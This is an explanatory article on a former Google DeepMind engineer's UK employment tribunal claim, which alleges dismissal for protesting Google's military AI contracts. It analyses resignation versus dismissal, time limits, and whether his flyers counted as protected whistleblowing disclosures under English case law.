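# The DeepMind engineer's tribunal claim against Google: whistleblowing and belief discrimination in UK employment law

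## The dispute and the three claims

A former London-based research engineer at Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, has brought a claim against Google in the English employment tribunals. He alleges that Google dismissed him in the autumn of 2025 because he had told colleagues that the company was complicit in war crimes in Gaza. He claims unfair dismissal, detriment (disadvantageous treatment) for whistleblowing, and discrimination because of his belief that no one should be complicit in war crimes. Google disputes his account. The claim became public on 20 May 2026, and by early December 2026 no judgment or hearing date had appeared.

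The case involves both whistleblowing law, which protects people who pass on certain kinds of information about wrongdoing, and discrimination law, which protects people who hold certain kinds of belief. An employee who tells colleagues that their employer is helping an army commit crimes might be protected by both, one or neither, depending largely on exactly what he said, to whom, and what happened next.

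### From the pledge to the end of his employment

The dispute began with a change in company policy. In 2018 Google's staff objected to its part in a Pentagon research project on using AI to help weapons systems identify targets. Google left the project and published a set of AI Principles, including a list of applications it would not pursue. A stored copy of Google's *Our Principles* rules out weapons and any other technology that serves mainly to injure people or to "directly facilitate" their injury. It also rules out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" and technology whose purpose goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It adds that the list may evolve.

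In 2024, before the company rewrote its AI Principles, DeepMind staff circulated an internal letter arguing that any involvement with the military or with weapons makers went against those principles and the laboratory's mission. TIME reported that the letter cited Google's supply of cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli military under Project Nimbus, a wider contract with Israel.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, announced new principles in a Google blog post, *Responsible AI*. They described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead it. The post did not mention the old promises, as AFP noted in Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Google kept a general undertaking to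 stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but dropped its flat refusal to work in the two named areas. It promised instead to assess whether each project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks, and to consider whether a customer needs custom research or only general-purpose technology.

A company can usually rewrite its own principles, and breaking a voluntary pledge is not in itself unlawful, so the engineer needs more than the pledge to support a whistleblowing claim. The change to the principles explains his timing and what he and his colleagues were arguing about.

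Several hundred employees signed a petition asking Google to reverse the decision, and the engineer was among them. He also raised Google's support for the Israeli military on internal discussion forums, by email and on flyers. IBTimes UK's *Google Accused of Retaliation After Reportedly Sacking Employee*, which relays the Guardian's report of the claim, gives the flyers' wording: "Google provides military AI to forces committing genocide", followed by the question "Is your paycheck worth this?" He left them around DeepMind's London offices. In his emails he criticised the removal of the pledge and urged colleagues to consider joining a union, the United Tech and Allied Workers. (Dismissing someone for taking part in union activities can be unlawful under a separate statute. The published accounts list no such claim.)

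Google's human resources department then called him into meetings. According to Foxglove's *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower*, the meetings left him with the strong impression that Google discouraged any communication that criticised the new principles or linked Google UK to the war. He then distributed more flyers and posters, and his employment ended afterwards.

Foxglove, a British campaign group that works on technology and labour, is supporting the claim. The law firm Leigh Day represents the engineer, and its lawyer Michael Newman expects the case to be important in showing what protection employees have when they speak out about armies' use of their employer's products. The engineer, who is of Palestinian heritage, told the Guardian, in remarks that NDTV reproduced, that working at a leading AI laboratory had been "a childhood dream" before he came to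 feel he was betraying "humanity and your people". He is anonymous, which Foxglove describes as his position "at this stage". Tribunals normally hold hearings in public and name the parties in their judgments, so he would probably need an order from the tribunal to stay anonymous through a full hearing.

### Where the accounts conflict

There is less public evidence than the amount of coverage suggests. Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel* follows Foxglove's statement closely and adds a comment from Google. IBTimes UK and NDTV both repeat the Guardian, so the four articles amount to about two accounts, both of which start from the engineer's side. Tribunals publish their judgments online, but not the claimant's claim form or the employer's response form.

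Foxglove dates the dismissal to October 2025, while Computer Weekly and the two outlets that relay the Guardian's reporting date it to September. Both dates could be right if, for example, Google told the engineer in September and his contract ran into October, but neither Foxglove nor Computer Weekly explains the gap. The date matters because the time limit for an unfair dismissal claim runs from the day the employment ended.

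IBTimes UK and NDTV, citing the Guardian, report that Google treats the engineer as having resigned rather than been dismissed. He denies that he resigned. This is the most consequential disagreement in the case so far, because someone who resigned freely cannot bring a claim about being dismissed.

The reports are also unclear about the meetings. Foxglove and Computer Weekly say they were with human resources, while NDTV mentions only a manager. Foxglove writes of a "strong impression", while Computer Weekly reports more flatly that Google "actively discouraged" him from such communications. The difference would matter to a tribunal. If someone gave him a clear instruction and he then printed more flyers, Google can say that he disobeyed it. If he had only an impression, that argument is much weaker, but so is any complaint that the meeting itself amounted to a threat. A smaller discrepancy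 concerns the petition, which Foxglove says he helped organise and Computer Weekly says he signed, though he may well have done both.

Google has said little in public. A DeepMind spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the engineer's account "does not accurately reflect the facts" and added only that Google would not terminate an employee for sharing opinions or engaging in constructive debate in line with its policies. Because that assurance is limited to conduct in line with its policies, Google could still argue that flyers accusing the company of arming a genocide broke those policies, whatever it thinks of the opinion behind them.

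A colleague's account gives some idea of how Google applied those policies. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) profiles Sofia Liguori, another DeepMind research engineer in London, who returned from maternity leave in August 2025 and began posting news articles about Project Nimbus in internal channels. Liguori says that posts containing the word "genocide" were removed for breaking internal rules against "aggressive language". Her account covers only her own posts and does not prove how Google treated anyone else, but it comes from the same office in roughly the same months and concerns the word on the engineer's flyers. Liguori resigned in October 2026. Breese reports that in early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not hold former employees to its contractual ban on criticism, which removes one deterrent for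 former colleagues who might want to talk about the same period.

The dispute has also become part of a larger campaign. On 5 May 2026, two weeks before the claim became public, DeepMind's UK staff asked management to recognise two unions, after 98% of the Communication Workers Union's members there backed the move. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, links the request to anger over a new Google contract with the Pentagon. None of this is relevant to why the engineer's job ended the previous autumn.

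### What an employment tribunal is

Employment tribunals began about sixty years ago to hear employers' appeals against industrial training levies. They are now "the main forum for deciding disputes between workers and employers", according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Employment Tribunals (England and Wales)*. An Employment Judge chairs every hearing, sometimes with two lay members who have workplace experience. The Judiciary's *Who sits on an Employment Tribunal panel?* gives a figure of about 500 Employment Judges in England and Wales. About two thirds of them work part-time, and most of these part-timers are still in private legal practice.

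A tribunal's decision binds only the two parties. Either side may appeal to the Employment Appeal Tribunal (EAT), but only on a point of law, so an appeal arguing that the tribunal believed the wrong witness will generally fail. An English case can then go to the Court of Appeal and finally to the Supreme Court. Employment tribunals must follow the EAT's rulings, the EAT must follow the Court of Appeal's, and all three must follow the Supreme Court's.

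This ranking affects how far either side can rely on earlier cases. A Bristol tribunal, for instance, upheld a philosophical belief claim by David Miller, a professor whom the University of Bristol had dismissed in 2021 after comments about Zionism. In *Anti-Zionist academic successful in claim for philosophical belief discrimination*, the barristers' chambers 11KBW expected the judgment to interest employers under pressure to regulate staff speech about Gaza. The engineer's lawyers can cite the judgment, but a London tribunal could decline to follow it.

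The tribunal applies the ordinary civil standard of proof, the balance of probabilities, and accepts a fact if it is more likely than not to be true. The burden of proof depends on the issue. If Google denies that it dismissed the engineer, he must prove that it did. In an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, Google must then prove its reason for dismissing him. In a discrimination claim, the engineer must first prove facts from which the tribunal could infer discrimination. Google then loses unless it proves another explanation.

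The whistleblowing test depends on what the engineer reasonably believed, and the belief claim depends on what he believed and how Google treated him because of it. An employment judge can therefore decide these claims without ruling on whether anyone committed genocide in Gaza.

The two main statutes, the Employment Rights Act 1996 and the Equality Act 2010, apply in England, Wales and Scotland, and so to an engineer in London. Northern Ireland has its own legislation because most areas of employment law are devolved there, according to the CIPD, the professional body for personnel managers. What follows may therefore not apply there.

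### The three claims

The Employment Rights Act 1996 offers two routes to winning the unfair dismissal claim. On the ordinary route, the employer must show that it dismissed the employee for a reason the Act accepts, such as misconduct, and the tribunal then decides whether the employer acted reasonably in dismissing for that reason. An employee dismissed in autumn 2025 generally needed two years' service to use this route, and the reports do not say how long the engineer had worked there. The second route is automatically unfair dismissal, which applies if the main reason for the dismissal was that the employee made a protected disclosure. The dismissal is then unfair even if the employer followed a careful procedure, and length of service does not matter. Foxglove describes the dismissal as contrary to the legal protection for whistleblowers, so the engineer is evidently relying on the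 second route, though he may also argue the first.

Protection against whistleblowing detriment is in the same Act, added by Parliament through the *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998*. A worker must first make a qualifying disclosure. According to the UK Government's *Strengthening protections for whistleblowers*, the worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that it tends to show a past, present or likely future failure of a kind on the statutory list. That list includes breach of a legal obligation, and the engineer cites the obligation under international law to prevent genocide. A qualifying disclosure becomes a protected disclosure only if the worker makes it to a recipient the Act permits and meets the Act's conditions. Section 47B then gives the worker a right not to suffer detriment from the employer on the ground that they made the protected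 disclosure.

Under *Part V Protection from suffering detriment in employment* (2012), the right in section 47B does not apply where the worker is an employee and the detriment amounts to dismissal. In a claim against the employer for its own acts, the detriment claim therefore covers earlier treatment, such as a warning or a threat in a meeting, while the dismissal itself is dealt with as unfair dismissal. However, the Court of Appeal held in 2018 that an employee can sue an individual colleague over a decision to dismiss. The treatment must also be linked to the protected disclosure. HR Grapevine's *Google employee loses tribunal after alleging retaliation for reporting sexual comments* (2026) describes another Google worker who persuaded a London tribunal that her complaint about a colleague was a protected disclosure, but lost because the tribunal found no link between the complaint and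 the treatment she objected to.

Belief discrimination claims rest on the Equality Act 2010, which protects philosophical as well as religious beliefs. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Newman used the Act's phrase when he said publicly that no one should fear being "treated less favourably" for saying that they should not be complicit in war crimes. The engineer needs no minimum service for this claim and need not have disclosed any information. He does have to show that his belief meets the legal tests for protection, which not every sincere opinion does. He must also address the distinction between holding a belief and manifesting it, which means acting or speaking in a way closely and directly connected with it, because employers have more room to restrict manifestation. Such claims have succeeded. In *Tribunal finds council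 sacked woman over her beliefs* (2026), the engineer's law firm, Leigh Day, announced a ruling against Manchester City Council, which had unfairly dismissed an employee after colleagues objected to her gender-critical beliefs (broadly, that biological sex is real and cannot change).

### The questions in order

The claims overlap, but they do not stand or fall together. If the tribunal finds that the engineer freely resigned, he loses the unfair dismissal claim and could still pursue a complaint about the meetings. If it finds that his flyers disclosed nothing in the legal sense, both whistleblowing arguments fail and the belief claim survives. A tribunal working through everything would have to decide:

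1. Did Google dismiss him, or did he resign?
2. Did his posts, emails and flyers disclose information, or did they only express opinions and accusations?
3. Did he reasonably believe that the information tended to show a breach of a legal obligation, or another listed wrong, and that disclosing it was in the public interest?
4. Does telling colleagues count, or did he have to tell his employer or some other recipient that the Act accepts?
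5. Was a protected disclosure the main reason for any dismissal, and did it influence the way Google treated him beforehand? If Google acted on his conduct instead, was dismissal a reasonable response?
6. Is the belief that no one should be complicit in war crimes a protected belief?
7. Did Google act because of that belief or because of the way he expressed it, and if the latter, was its response proportionate, meaning that it served a legitimate aim and went no further than that aim justified?
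8. If he wins on any of this, what should Google have to pay or do?

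## Did he resign, or was he dismissed?

Ordinary and whistleblowing claims for unfair dismissal under the *Employment Rights Act 1996* both require a dismissal, so the tribunal would have to decide early whether the engineer resigned, as Google reportedly maintains. His complaints of whistleblowing detriment and belief discrimination depend less on the answer, since both can rest on the meetings Google called while he still worked there. But most of his losses came when the job ended, so winning on the meetings alone would probably bring only a small award.

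### What counts as a dismissal

Under section 95, an employer dismisses someone if it ends the contract, with or without notice, or lets a fixed-term contract run out without renewing it. No report suggests that the engineer was on a fixed term. The section also covers constructive dismissal, where an employee resigns because the employer's conduct entitles him to leave without notice.

An employee who is already under notice of dismissal and gives notice to leave sooner still counts as dismissed, for the reason the employer had when it gave notice. For example, if Google gave the engineer notice in September and he wrote back with an earlier leaving date, his reply would read like a resignation, but in law Google would still have dismissed him.

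The press reports do not show whether he alleges that he resigned or was dismissed. Computer Weekly writes that Google "formally dismissed" him, while IBTimes UK says he was "effectively removed from his role" after meetings with human resources. Both phrases are journalists' paraphrases, and "effectively removed" would fit a case in which Google never sent a dismissal letter.

### When words amount to a resignation

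The test for disputed resignations comes from the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *R Omar v Epping Forest District Citizens Advice* (2023). Mr Omar, a supervisor at a legal advice centre, lost his temper with his line manager in February 2020 over holiday dates, swore at her and used words of resignation. On his account, the chief executive met them both that afternoon and they agreed to go on working together. Two days later, he said, the chief executive told him the manager had changed her mind and his resignation would stand. An employment tribunal found that he had resigned. On appeal, Judge Stout ordered a fresh hearing because the tribunal had never established what he said that morning, how he appeared when he said it, or what happened at the later meetings.

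Her judgment reduces about 45 years of case law to what would have been apparent to a reasonable bystander in the listener's position. It must have been apparent that the employee was resigning or giving notice there and then, not just announcing an intention to resign later. It must also have been apparent that he "really intended" it, meaning that he seemed genuine and in his right mind, even if resigning was foolish.

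The employee's private intention is irrelevant, and he cannot withdraw a resignation without the employer's agreement. The tribunal judges his words as of the moment he spoke or wrote them, and later events matter only as evidence of the circumstances at that moment. Judge Stout accepted that the distinction between a resignation the employee never really meant and one he later regretted is very fine.

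The cases she reviewed show roughly when an employee's words count as a resignation. In *Sothern* (1981) an experienced office manager said "I am resigning" at the end of a partners' meeting. The Court of Appeal held that she had resigned, although she came back to work the next day believing she still had a job. In *Mackay* (1989) a health board employee announced after an argument that she was leaving, then wrote a clear letter saying so. Three weeks later she asked to withdraw it. Scotland's Court of Session found for the employer, largely because of the letter.

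Employees have done better where they spoke in anger or under pressure. In *Barclay* (1983), a council parks worker with a mental impairment had a row with his manager and asked for his "books", which was then widely understood as resigning. He turned up for work the following Monday, and the EAT held that the council should have checked whether he meant to resign. In another case, a security officer suspended over missing money told a superior, by the superior's account, that he was "jacking the job in", but the Court of Appeal let stand a finding that he had not resigned.

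Judges had disagreed about how much weight to give the employer's understanding of what an employee said. One judge in *Sothern* had treated the employer's understanding of plain words as decisive, even if a reasonable employer would have understood them differently. Judge Stout rejected that view, partly because it would let an opportunistic employer seize on words an employee did not mean and so get rid of someone it could not have fairly dismissed. If Google's only evidence of a resignation is something the engineer said in a heated meeting, his lawyers will surely use this reasoning. By September 2025 he had signed a petition against company policy and left flyers around the office accusing Google of arming a genocide, so it would not be hard to suggest that Google was glad to hear anything that sounded like a resignation.

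No published account gives the words that Google relies on. If he sent a composed email of resignation, he will have serious difficulty arguing that he was dismissed, since *Omar* treats writing as a sign of thought and care. If he spoke in a meeting, the notes of that meeting will be the central document. A remark such as "I can't keep working here if this goes on" would probably not count as a resignation, because it describes what he might do later.

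His behaviour afterwards would also count, including whether he came to work the next day or protested when Google closed his accounts. It would also matter whether anyone at Google asked him to confirm that he was leaving, and what he answered. Foxglove and Computer Weekly both report that he distributed more flyers after he met human resources. If Google says that he resigned at one of those meetings, the later flyering suggests that he thought he still worked there, though *Sothern* shows that this is not conclusive.

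A resignation can also count as a dismissal. If an employer tells an employee to resign or be dismissed, and he resigns because of the threat, tribunals generally treat the employer as having ended the contract. The position is different if he resigned because he had negotiated terms he was content with. The employee has to prove the threat, which can be hard if it was made in private. In *Miss Kurdybelska v Staffline Recruitment Limited*, the Employment Tribunal rejected a claim by an account coordinator who said her employer had told her at a meeting in March 2025 to resign on the spot or be dismissed for gross misconduct.

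### Constructive dismissal as a fallback

Even if the tribunal finds that the engineer resigned, he could argue that Google's conduct forced him to. He would have to show that Google breached his contract seriously enough to entitle him to treat it as over, and that he left because of the breach. Bad treatment short of such a breach would not be enough. He must also not have affirmed the contract in the meantime by acting in a way that showed he accepted it as still binding.

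Delay before resigning is the usual problem in a constructive dismissal claim, but it does not always defeat the claim. In *Dr Kate Barry v Upper Thames Medical Group & Ors*, heard in September 2025, the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that a tribunal had been wrong to find that a doctor had affirmed her contract before she resigned.

He would most likely rely on a breach of the duty, which courts read into every employment contract, not to destroy trust and confidence between the parties without proper cause. Threatening his job because he reported what he reasonably believed to be unlawful conduct might breach that duty, but asking him to keep political material off the office walls probably would not. This argument is hard to reconcile with his reported position that he never resigned, but claimants often plead both in the alternative, as Mr Omar did at first. Mr Omar lost on this argument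 because he had not said that he resigned in response to a breach.

### What if Google honestly thought he had resigned?

The tribunal may decide that he did not resign, but that the managers involved sincerely believed he had. The Employment Appeal Tribunal's decision in *Impact Recruitment Services Ltd v Korpysa* (2025) covers that situation, and it helps Google more than one might expect.

Ms Korpysa worked in a warehouse through an employment agency. When the warehouse laid off most of its agency staff during the March 2020 lockdown, she texted the agency's account manager to ask for a call. After the call, he believed that she had a new job and had asked for her P45, the tax form that employers give to staff who leave. Two of the three tribunal members accepted that she had asked only for a copy of her contract. They found that the agency dismissed her when it sent the P45, and that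 a mistaken belief that an employee had resigned could not be a fair reason for dismissal.

On appeal, Judge Auerbach disagreed with the last step. He held that the reason for such a dismissal is the mistaken belief itself, which can in principle be a fair reason. The tribunal should have considered whether the manager's belief was reasonable and whether he had taken the steps any reasonable employer would take to check it. The judge drew on *Ely* (1993), in which a man told his employer that he planned to take a job with a sister company in Australia, then changed his mind two months later. The employer insisted that he had already resigned. He had not, so the employer had dismissed him, but the Court of Appeal left in place a finding that the dismissal was fair.

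If Google dismissed the engineer mainly because it honestly but wrongly believed he had already resigned, that mistake could help it defend more than an ordinary unfair dismissal claim. The main reason for the dismissal would not be a protected disclosure, so the automatic protection for whistleblowers would not apply. The same reasoning would weaken a claim that the dismissal was discriminatory. The EAT did not decide this in *Korpysa*, which concerned neither kind of claim, so the argument extends that case's logic. It would fail if the tribunal found that managers only pretended to believe he had resigned, or that they chose to understand him as resigning because they wanted him gone.

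### If Google did dismiss him: ordinary fairness

In an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, section 98 recognises five potentially fair reasons for dismissal: the employee's capability or qualifications, his conduct, redundancy, a legal bar on continuing to employ him, and "some other substantial reason". Under *Korpysa*, an employer's mistaken belief that the employee had resigned falls into the last category. If Google dismissed him over the flyers, it would presumably plead conduct.

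To judge whether dismissing him for it was reasonable, the tribunal would ask the standard questions for misconduct cases, listed in the Employment Tribunal's *J Dutchman v JD Sports Gyms Ltd*. These are whether the employer genuinely believed that the employee had done it, whether it had reasonable grounds for that belief after a fair and reasonable investigation, whether the procedure was otherwise fair, and whether dismissal was within the range of reasonable responses.

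The "range of reasonable responses" test is easier for employers to meet than many claimants expect, because the tribunal may not substitute its own view of what should have happened. If a reasonable employer could either give a final warning or dismiss someone for flyers like these, the dismissal is fair even if every member of the tribunal would have chosen the warning.

Little dispute seems to exist over whether he distributed the flyers, so a fair investigation would have looked mainly at what human resources had told him beforehand, whether the policy on flyers was clear, and how Google had treated colleagues who broke the same rules. His colleague Sofia Liguori says that Google removed her posts about "genocide" but does not say that it disciplined her. His lawyers could use her case as a comparison, although a poster on an office wall is not quite the same as a post on an internal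 channel.

Under section 98, the tribunal must also consider the employer's size and administrative resources. Google cannot excuse a rough procedure on that ground, as a small firm sometimes can.

Google argues both that the engineer resigned and that, if he was dismissed, the dismissal was a fair response to misconduct. These defences are hard to reconcile, because an employer that believes someone has resigned has no reason to hold a disciplinary hearing. If Google didn't hold one, it will struggle to show that the dismissal was fair. If it did, the tribunal will want to know why it disciplined someone it believed had resigned.

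### How long he had worked there

An ordinary unfair dismissal claim required two years' continuous service, as DavidsonMorris' *Section 98 Employment Rights Act Explained (2026)* sets out. No report gives the engineer's start date, so it is unclear whether he qualified. He needed to have started by 1 October 2023 if his employment ended on 30 September 2025, or by 1 November 2023 if it ended on 31 October 2025.

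Section 108 exempts whistleblowing dismissals from the two-year rule, and also any dismissal whose main reason is, or relates to, the employee's political opinions or affiliation. Parliament added the political exception in 2013, after the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of Arthur Redfearn, a driver whose employer had dismissed him when he won a council seat for the British National Party. The exception lets a newer employee bring a claim but does not make his dismissal automatically unfair, so he would still have to win on the section 98 test. It could help the engineer if he had less than two years' service and the tribunal found that his flyers disclosed nothing, because he could still say that Google dismissed him for a reason relating to his political opinion about arming Israel. Google would answer that it objected to the flyering and not to the opinion, but the phrase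 "relates to" is broad.

The qualifying period falls to six months for dismissals from 1 January 2027, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Employment Rights Act hub*, so the change does not help someone whose job ended in 2025.

### Did he file in time?

The engineer had three months to bring an unfair dismissal claim, counting from and including the day his employment ended. If Google gave him notice in September that ran out in October, the three months began on the October date. A letter dismissing an employee immediately normally takes effect only when the employee has read it or has had a reasonable chance to.

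He also had to contact Acas, the public conciliation service, before filing. Acas offers to help the parties settle and issues a certificate if they do not. The time limit pauses during conciliation, and a claimant who contacted Acas in time has at least a month from the certificate to file, as Capsticks' *Advisory, Conciliation and Arbitration Service (Acas) Early Conciliation Period extended* (2025) explains. According to Brightmine's *Early conciliation period increases from six to 12 weeks*, the maximum conciliation period rose from six weeks to twelve for anyone who submitted the Acas form on or after 1 December 2025. That date falls within the engineer's three-month time limit on either version of when his job ended, so his deadline depends heavily on when he contacted Acas.

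The dates below assume that conciliation ran its full length and that Acas issued the certificate exactly six or twelve weeks after he contacted it.

| Employment ended | Last day to contact Acas | Last filing date if he contacted Acas on 30 November 2025 (six weeks) | Last filing date if he contacted Acas on the last possible day (twelve weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | 29 December 2025 | 11 February 2026 | 23 April 2026 |
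| 31 October 2025 | 30 January 2026 | 13 March 2026 | 24 May 2026 |

In the top row, twelve weeks from contact on 29 December gives a certificate date of 23 March 2026, and the extra month runs to 23 April. In the bottom row, contact on 30 November pauses the time limit for six weeks, which moves the original deadline of 30 January to 13 March. The guaranteed month makes no difference there because it would have ended on 11 February.

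The claim became public on 20 May 2026, and reports that week described it as already lodged. If the job ended in September, he had to file by 23 April to be in time. If it ended on 31 October, he could have filed as late as the week of those reports. Foxglove dates the dismissal to October, while some outlets say September. This difference could decide whether the claim is in time, but only if he filed between 24 April and 20 May. An earlier filing seems more likely because he had solicitors acting for him.

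Complaints about the meetings have earlier deadlines than a complaint about dismissal. Time normally runs from the day of the meeting, and contacting Acas cannot extend a time limit that has already expired. For a meeting on 1 September 2025, he needed to contact Acas by 30 November. A claimant who waited until late December would be in time to complain about a dismissal on 30 September but too late for the meeting, unless he could show that the meeting was part of a series of similar acts, or of a continuing course of discrimination, that ended within the time limit. These deadlines matter most if the tribunal finds that he was not dismissed, because the meetings may then be his only remaining grounds for a claim.

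A tribunal can accept a late claim, but the test depends on the kind of claim. For unfair dismissal and whistleblowing detriment, he would have to show that it was not reasonably practicable to file in time and that he then filed within a reasonable further period. This test is strict, particularly for claimants with lawyers, because the tribunal generally treats a lawyer's mistakes as the client's own. But the judge must consider the claimant's actual explanation. In *R Olyazadeh v Newcastle University* (2025), the Employment Appeal Tribunal found that the judge below had made an error in the case of a woman who said the confused history of her proceedings had misled her about when to file. For discrimination, the tribunal may allow any further time it thinks "just and equitable", which gives it much more discretion. A late filing could therefore end the unfair dismissal claim while the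 belief claim continues.

Most tribunal time limits have since doubled to six months, but Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* notes that the longer limit applies only to acts and terminations on or after 1 October 2026, a year too late to apply to his claim.

### The claim he is not reported to have made

The engineer also urged colleagues to join a union, and IBTimes UK reports that his tribunal claim mentions this. Under the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, a dismissal is automatically unfair if the main reason was that the employee belonged to an independent union or took part in its activities outside working hours, or during them with the employer's consent. He would need no minimum length of service to claim on this ground. However, none of the accounts reports that he attributes the dismissal to union activity.

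There may be good reasons for that. Recruiting colleagues for a union can count as taking part in its activities, but campaigning on a workplace issue does not become union activity just because the campaigner is a member. In *Chant v Aquaboats* (1978) the EAT held that a union member who organised a petition about unsafe machinery was not protected, even though a union official had looked over the text. The engineer's petition and flyers were about weapons and Gaza, and the invitation to join the United Tech and Allied Workers seems to have come in his emails, which also criticised the company's principles. Google told Computer Weekly that it respects every employee's right to join a union and does not treat union members differently.

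If evidence emerged that managers were mainly worried about the recruiting, he could ask the tribunal for permission to amend his claim. The tribunal would be more likely to agree if the claim form already describes the organising, because he would then be putting a new legal label on facts Google has known about from the start.

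## Did his flyers and emails disclose information?

Both of the engineer's whistleblowing arguments require at least one of his messages to be a qualifying disclosure under section 43B of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. His flyers, emails, petition and forum posts could qualify even though they look more like campaigning than a typical whistleblower's report to a manager, because section 43B has no rule about form or tone. Whether they do qualify depends on their content and his beliefs.

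### What the definition requires

In *Williams v Michelle Brown* (2019) Judge Auerbach, who later decided *Korpysa*, divided the definition into five requirements:

1. The worker disclosed information.
2. He believed that the disclosure was in the public interest.
3. That belief was reasonable.
4. He believed that the information tended to show one of the wrongs listed in the Act.
5. That belief was reasonable too.

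When the engineer lost his job, the list contained six wrongs:

- a criminal offence
- a failure to comply with a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
- danger to the health or safety of any individual
- damage to the environment
- deliberate concealment of information about any of these

The wrong can be past, present or likely to happen. The *Employment Rights Act 2025* added sexual harassment to the list of wrongs from 6 April 2026, so the change does not affect flyers from 2025. Before then, as the UK Government explains, a worker reporting sexual harassment had to fit it under an existing category such as health and safety.

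Under section 43B(2) it does not matter where the wrong happened or which country's law applies to it, so the engineer can rely on events in Gaza. Foxglove describes a claim under the second heading. The health and safety heading, which no published account mentions, might also suit him because it covers danger to anyone and does not require a breach of the law.

### Information and allegation

For years employers could argue that an allegation against them did not disclose information, relying on *Cavendish Munro Professional Risks Management Ltd v Geduld*, which the EAT decided in 2009. Mr Geduld, a director and employee of an insurance broker, fell out with his two fellow directors, who removed him from the board. His solicitors sent them a letter that offered to settle and threatened legal action, but described his complaints only in very general terms. The company dismissed him at once.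 He had worked there for less than a year, too short for an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, so he argued that the letter was a protected disclosure.

The employment tribunal agreed with him, but the EAT did not. It held that giving information means conveying facts, and that the letter only stated his position in a negotiation. The EAT gave the example of a hospital worker, who gives information by reporting that nobody has cleaned the wards for two weeks and that sharps were lying around yesterday, but makes an allegation by telling managers that they are not complying with health and safety requirements.

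Many lawyers took this to mean that a statement had to be either information or an allegation. McFarlane (2009), in *Whistleblowing*, summarised the ruling for employment lawyers that November, writing that "it is not enough to make an allegation". An employment tribunal later applied the same reading to Karen Kilraine, who managed school improvement projects for Wandsworth council. She had written to a manager about "numerous incidents of inappropriate behaviour" towards her. Six months later she emailed human resources, saying that her line manager had brushed her off when she reported a safeguarding problem at a school. The tribunal struck out her case on both messages because it thought they contained allegations and no information.

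The Court of Appeal rejected that approach in *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth* (2018). Lord Justice Sales pointed out that a statement can be both information and an allegation. For example, "The wards have not been cleaned" gives information, but it is also an allegation if the hospital denies it. The wording of the Act supports him, since its rules on disclosures to regulators refer to the information and "any allegation contained in it". A statement must have "sufficient factual content and specificity" to be capable of tending to show one of the listed wrongs. Whether it does is a matter of judgment for the tribunal that hears the evidence.

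Ms Kilraine still lost. In the EAT, Mr Justice Langstaff had observed that without the word "inappropriate", nothing specific remained in her letter. Her email did contain facts, because it recounted what her line manager had said. But one unhelpful answer did not tend to show that the council lacked proper arrangements for protecting children, as required by the duty she was by then relying on.

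Google therefore cannot defeat the whistleblowing claims just by calling the flyers accusations. It would have to show that they contained too little fact.

### Three messages compared

The flyer's main sentence was "Google provides military AI to forces committing genocide". This is more specific than "you are breaking the law" because it identifies a supplier, a type of product and a type of customer, and presents the supply as continuing. It omits which army and product are involved and how the army uses the product. If one removes "committing genocide", as Langstaff removed "inappropriate", the sentence states only that Google sells military AI to armed forces. That is a general factual claim, but the trade it describes is often lawful. The allegation of wrongdoing is a legal conclusion about the customer, with no events to support it. On its own, the sentence is closer to the hospital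 worker's general complaint than to the report about sharps. A tribunal could still find it specific enough, and Google would have difficulty overturning that finding on appeal.

The flyer's question, "Is your paycheck worth this?", appeals to colleagues' consciences but conveys no facts, so it could not qualify as a disclosure by itself. Google may cite it as evidence that the flyer was meant to persuade and not to inform. That argument has limited force because, after *Kilraine*, the test is only whether a message discloses information, even if it also aims to persuade.

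Compare an email with more detail. The one below is invented, as are the contract and the events in it, and no published account reports that the engineer sent anything like it:

> Under Project Larch, we have supplied our image recognition model to the defence ministry since March. The air force uses it to choose targets in the northern district. Last month it bombed a school there that it knew was full of families.

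This email names a contract, a customer and a use, and its recipients could check each statement. It would very probably count as information even though it never mentions genocide or any law. It might still count if some of it was false, provided the sender reasonably believed it showed wrongdoing.

An email like this is riskier than the flyer because its details might well be confidential. Section 43J makes a confidentiality clause void to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, but the worker finds out only afterwards whether a tribunal thinks he made one. A message also cannot qualify if the sender commits an offence by sending it, which could matter where a contract involves official secrets. But an employee who keeps to slogans to avoid leaking anything will find it harder to claim whistleblower protection.

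The press has mostly covered the flyers, but the engineer's posts on an internal forum may help his claim more. Nobody has published their wording. A forum post has room to describe a contract and link to sources, and if he did that, the post could qualify as a disclosure of information even if none of the flyers did.

### Reading messages together

Context can supply facts that the words leave out. In Lord Justice Sales's adaptation of the hospital example, the worker takes a manager to a ward, gestures at the sharps lying around and says only, "You are not complying with health and safety requirements". That would qualify as a disclosure of information, because both people can see what the worker means.

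Earlier messages can also help a communication qualify as a disclosure. In *Norbrook Laboratories v Shaw* (2014) a sales manager sent his employer several emails about the danger his team faced driving in snow. The EAT accepted that the emails could amount to a qualifying disclosure when read together, even if none would have done so alone.

On this reasoning, the engineer could argue that the flyer summarised what he had already set out in emails and posts. He could also argue that everyone at DeepMind knew the flyer referred to Project Nimbus, so the press coverage gave his readers the context, as the sharps did for the hospital manager.

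Google has a reasonable answer to each. A colleague who picked up a flyer in the kitchen had not necessarily read the posts. The emails to Mr Shaw's employer formed a single conversation, and a flyer left for anyone to pick up is harder to treat as part of one. Sharps on a ward floor are a plain fact that two people can see together, but the press coverage of Nimbus contained competing accounts of what the Israeli military used, and two readers of the flyer might have had different accounts in mind.

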